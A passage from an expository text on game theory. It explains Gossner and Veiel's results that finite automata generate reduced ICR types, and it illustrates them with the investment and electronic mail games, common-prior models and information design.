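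The harder part of the proof is showing that a single belief can produce all the rounds of a sequence, since each finite beginning might come from a different belief. Gossner and Veiel start with a belief that produces a long enough beginning. They then replace the other players' later rounds with ones in which actions survive as long as possible. The replacements stop changing within a bounded number of rounds, so the belief produces the rest of the sequence too.

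In the investment game, let type 0 of each player be certain that the state is bad and that the other player is also type 0. For n = 1, 2, 3, …, let type n be certain that the state is good and that the other player is type n − 1. Type n then loses Invest in round n + 1. A last type, ∞, is certain that the state is good and that the other player is type ∞, and it keeps both actions in every round. This list covers every reduced type. Each type on it is finite, because type n reaches only types numbered n or lower, and type ∞ reaches only type ∞. So for every type in the universal type space, some finite type keeps exactly the same actions in every round of this game.

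### Two continuation states for the investment game

The investment game has infinitely many reduced types, but a very small finite automaton generates them all. A finite automaton has finitely many labeled states, including a starting state, and a rule for which states may follow which. Moving from state to state and writing down the labels produces a sequence. Here each label is a set of actions, and each state represents all the ways a sequence can continue, so it is a "continuation state", unrelated to the payoff state θ.

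| Continuation state | Actions left | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Open (start) | Invest, Not | Open or closed |
| Closed | Not | Closed |

Two continuation states are enough because the possible continuations after one round with both actions are the same as those after fifty. Every type t₁ₖ in the electronic mail game eventually moves to the closed state, while t₁∞ always stays in the open state.

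The main theorem of Gossner and Veiel extends this to every finite game. For each player, a finite automaton generates all her reduced types and no other sequences. This is partly because action sets can only shrink. A player with m actions can lose actions in at most m − 1 rounds, so only the lengths of the stretches where her action set stays the same are unbounded.

These lengths matter in only finitely many ways. Checking the first and last rounds of each stretch and the final action set is enough to tell whether a sequence is possible. For any such selection of rounds, consider the list of all combinations of action sets that can occur in them. Moving every selected round one step later changes the list by a fixed rule, which collects the best replies to all beliefs about the old combinations. Because only finitely many lists are conceivable, applying the rule repeatedly must eventually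 produce a cycle, just as the last digits of the powers of 2 repeat 2, 4, 8, 6. Two long stretches therefore have the same effect if they end at the same point of the cycle.

The proof takes the set of possible sequences as given, so it does not give a practical way to compute the automaton from a table of payoffs. The automaton's steps are rounds of reasoning about a game that the players play once, which makes it different from the finite-state strategies of repeated games.

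### A game in which odd and even rounds differ

In one of Gossner and Veiel's examples, the cycle has length two. Each player chooses a or b. In the good state they want to make the same choice, and in the bad state player 1 should choose b and player 2 should choose a, whatever the other does. The table gives the chooser's payoff.

| | θ = 1, other chooses a | θ = 1, other chooses b | θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
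| Player 1 chooses a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 chooses a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 chooses b | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In round 1, only beliefs about the state can eliminate an action. If player 1 thinks the bad state is more likely than the good one, she keeps only b, while player 2 with the same belief keeps only a. In round 2, player 1 keeps only a if she gives probability above 1/2 to the state being good and player 2 having only a left. She has no new reason to keep only b in round 2, because types of player 2 with only b left first appear in that round. She can next be reduced to b in round 3.

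Player 1 can therefore lose action a only in odd rounds and action b only in even rounds, and the reverse is true of player 2. The automaton needs four continuation states: "only a", "only b", and two in which both actions remain. Two are enough for that case because it matters only whether the player has kept both actions for an odd or even number of rounds.

### What the reduced types leave out

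A reduced type records when an action is eliminated but not how much a player would lose by taking it. With α = 0.1, t₁₂ and the high type with 80 per cent accuracy have the same reduced type, although t₁₂ would lose at least 0.579 by investing and the high type only 0.08.

The description also must be redone when the game changes. If the loss from a failed investment is 1.5 instead of 2, the threshold for investing falls from 2/3 to 0.6. The high type with 80 per cent accuracy assigns probability 0.64 to the state being good and the other player also being high, so she now keeps both actions in every round. Type t₁₂ still loses Invest in round 2.

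The sequences also lack a useful distance. A sequence in which Invest drops out in round 1,000 agrees with "both actions forever" until that round but ends differently. Veiel observes in his thesis that the strategic type space has the same discontinuity in the product topology as the electronic mail game.

The finiteness result depends on ICR and on finite sets of actions and states. Under Ely and Pęski's independent rationalizability, action sets may not contain enough information about how a player's conjectures correlate other players' actions. Gossner and Veiel leave open whether finitely many richer descriptions would be enough.

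### Reduced types under a common prior

The numbered types for the investment game have no common prior, because type 1 is certain that the state is good and that the other player is type 0, while type 0 is certain that the state is bad. In *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability*, Gossner and Veiel consider starting from a model with a common prior and telling each player only her own sequence. Each sequence then defines a new type, whose belief is the average of the beliefs of all the original types with that sequence.

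In games with two actions, this method reproduces every sequence. An action survives only if a weighted sum of probabilities reaches a threshold, and the average of numbers on one side of a threshold is on the same side. With three actions, the method can fail. Let player 1's payoffs be as follows.

| | Other chooses x | Other chooses y | Other chooses z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
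| c | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

One type of player 1 is certain that the other player has only x and y left, so action a earns her 1 for sure. Another is certain that he has only x and z left, so action b does the same. Both types can justify a and b by expecting x, but neither can justify c. A third type merges these two with equal weight, and she may expect y in the first case and z in the second. Then a and b each earn her 1/2 on average, and c is her best reply.

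Gossner and Veiel solve this by adding one of finitely many tags to keep such types apart. A sequence needs tags only at the beginning and end of each constant stretch, so there are still countably many types. For every finite game and every common prior, the tagged sequences give a common-prior model with the same joint distribution of states and ICR sequences.

No finite model can achieve this for the electronic mail game, which gives positive probability to infinitely many sequences. But finite models can approximate just the joint distribution of the state and the final action sets. Gossner and Veiel keep each type's final action set and its action sets from the first M rounds, with tags where necessary, and merge all types that agree on these. The error in the probability of any event is at most the probability that some player's action set still changes after round M.

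In the electronic mail game without the separate case of common knowledge, this probability is (1 − α)ᴹ. With α = 0.1, it falls below 0.01 after 44 rounds, and the model has 24 types for player 1 and 23 for player 2. This is consistent with the 2006 result on common priors, because the original model here has a common prior and rare types may be wrong.

### Information design with finitely many parameters

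A chapter of Veiel's 2025 thesis, written with Gossner, applies the automaton to information design. It shows that a family with finitely many parameters generates every joint distribution of states and final action sets that can arise in a given game under some common-prior information structure. Without this result, a direct search for these distributions would have to cover type spaces of every size.

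In this family, each player learns a signal from a finite list and a number. The number is the sum of a random time common to all players and a bounded delay of her own. The common time follows a geometric distribution, so the chance of stopping is the same at every step, like the chance of losing a message in the electronic mail game. The number has no upper limit, so these structures can have infinitely many types even though a finite list of probabilities describes them.

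The chapter also proves that the possible distributions form a convex polyhedron, apart from some missing boundary points, so finitely many linear inequalities describe them. In the investment game, for example, suppose the good state has probability 0.9, and consider only structures in which both players always end up with the same final action set. Let x be the probability that the state is good and both keep Invest, and y the probability that the state is bad and both keep it. Players who keep Invest must on average give the good state probability at least 2/3, so x/(x + y) ≥ 2/3, or y ≤ x/2. Together with x ≤ 0.9 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.1, this describes a four-sided figure.

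To reach the point x = 0.7 and y = 0.05, a designer can publicly announce whether a case belongs to the group in which the players may invest. In the remaining cases, the good state has probability 0.2 and the bad state 0.05. If the players then exchange messages as in the electronic mail game, with α = 0.1, elimination rules out Invest for every type. The designer cannot reach a point with y = 0.1 and x below 0.9, because all the bad cases would then be in the group that may invest, leaving none to start the elimination in the remaining cases. But she can get as close to such a point as she likes.

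These results concern sets of surviving actions, which may contain more than one action. Gossner and Veiel leave for future work a description of which distributions of states and single actions are possible. A cautious designer can still use the sets by assuming that each player takes the surviving action worst for the designer.

Veiel's thesis does this for a company that sells priority service to two customers. Each customer chooses how much to pay, the one who pays more is served first, and a tie reduces the value of the service to both. If everyone knows the quality of the service, paying nothing can be rationalizable, so the company cannot count on any revenue. Suppose instead that some types know the quality is the highest possible, and that ties at that quality reduce the value so much that outbidding the other customer is always worthwhile. This eliminates low payments for these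 types, which in turn eliminates them for the other types, as in the electronic mail game. If ties reduce the value enough at the highest quality and little enough at every other quality, the company can secure nearly the whole value of the service to the customers.
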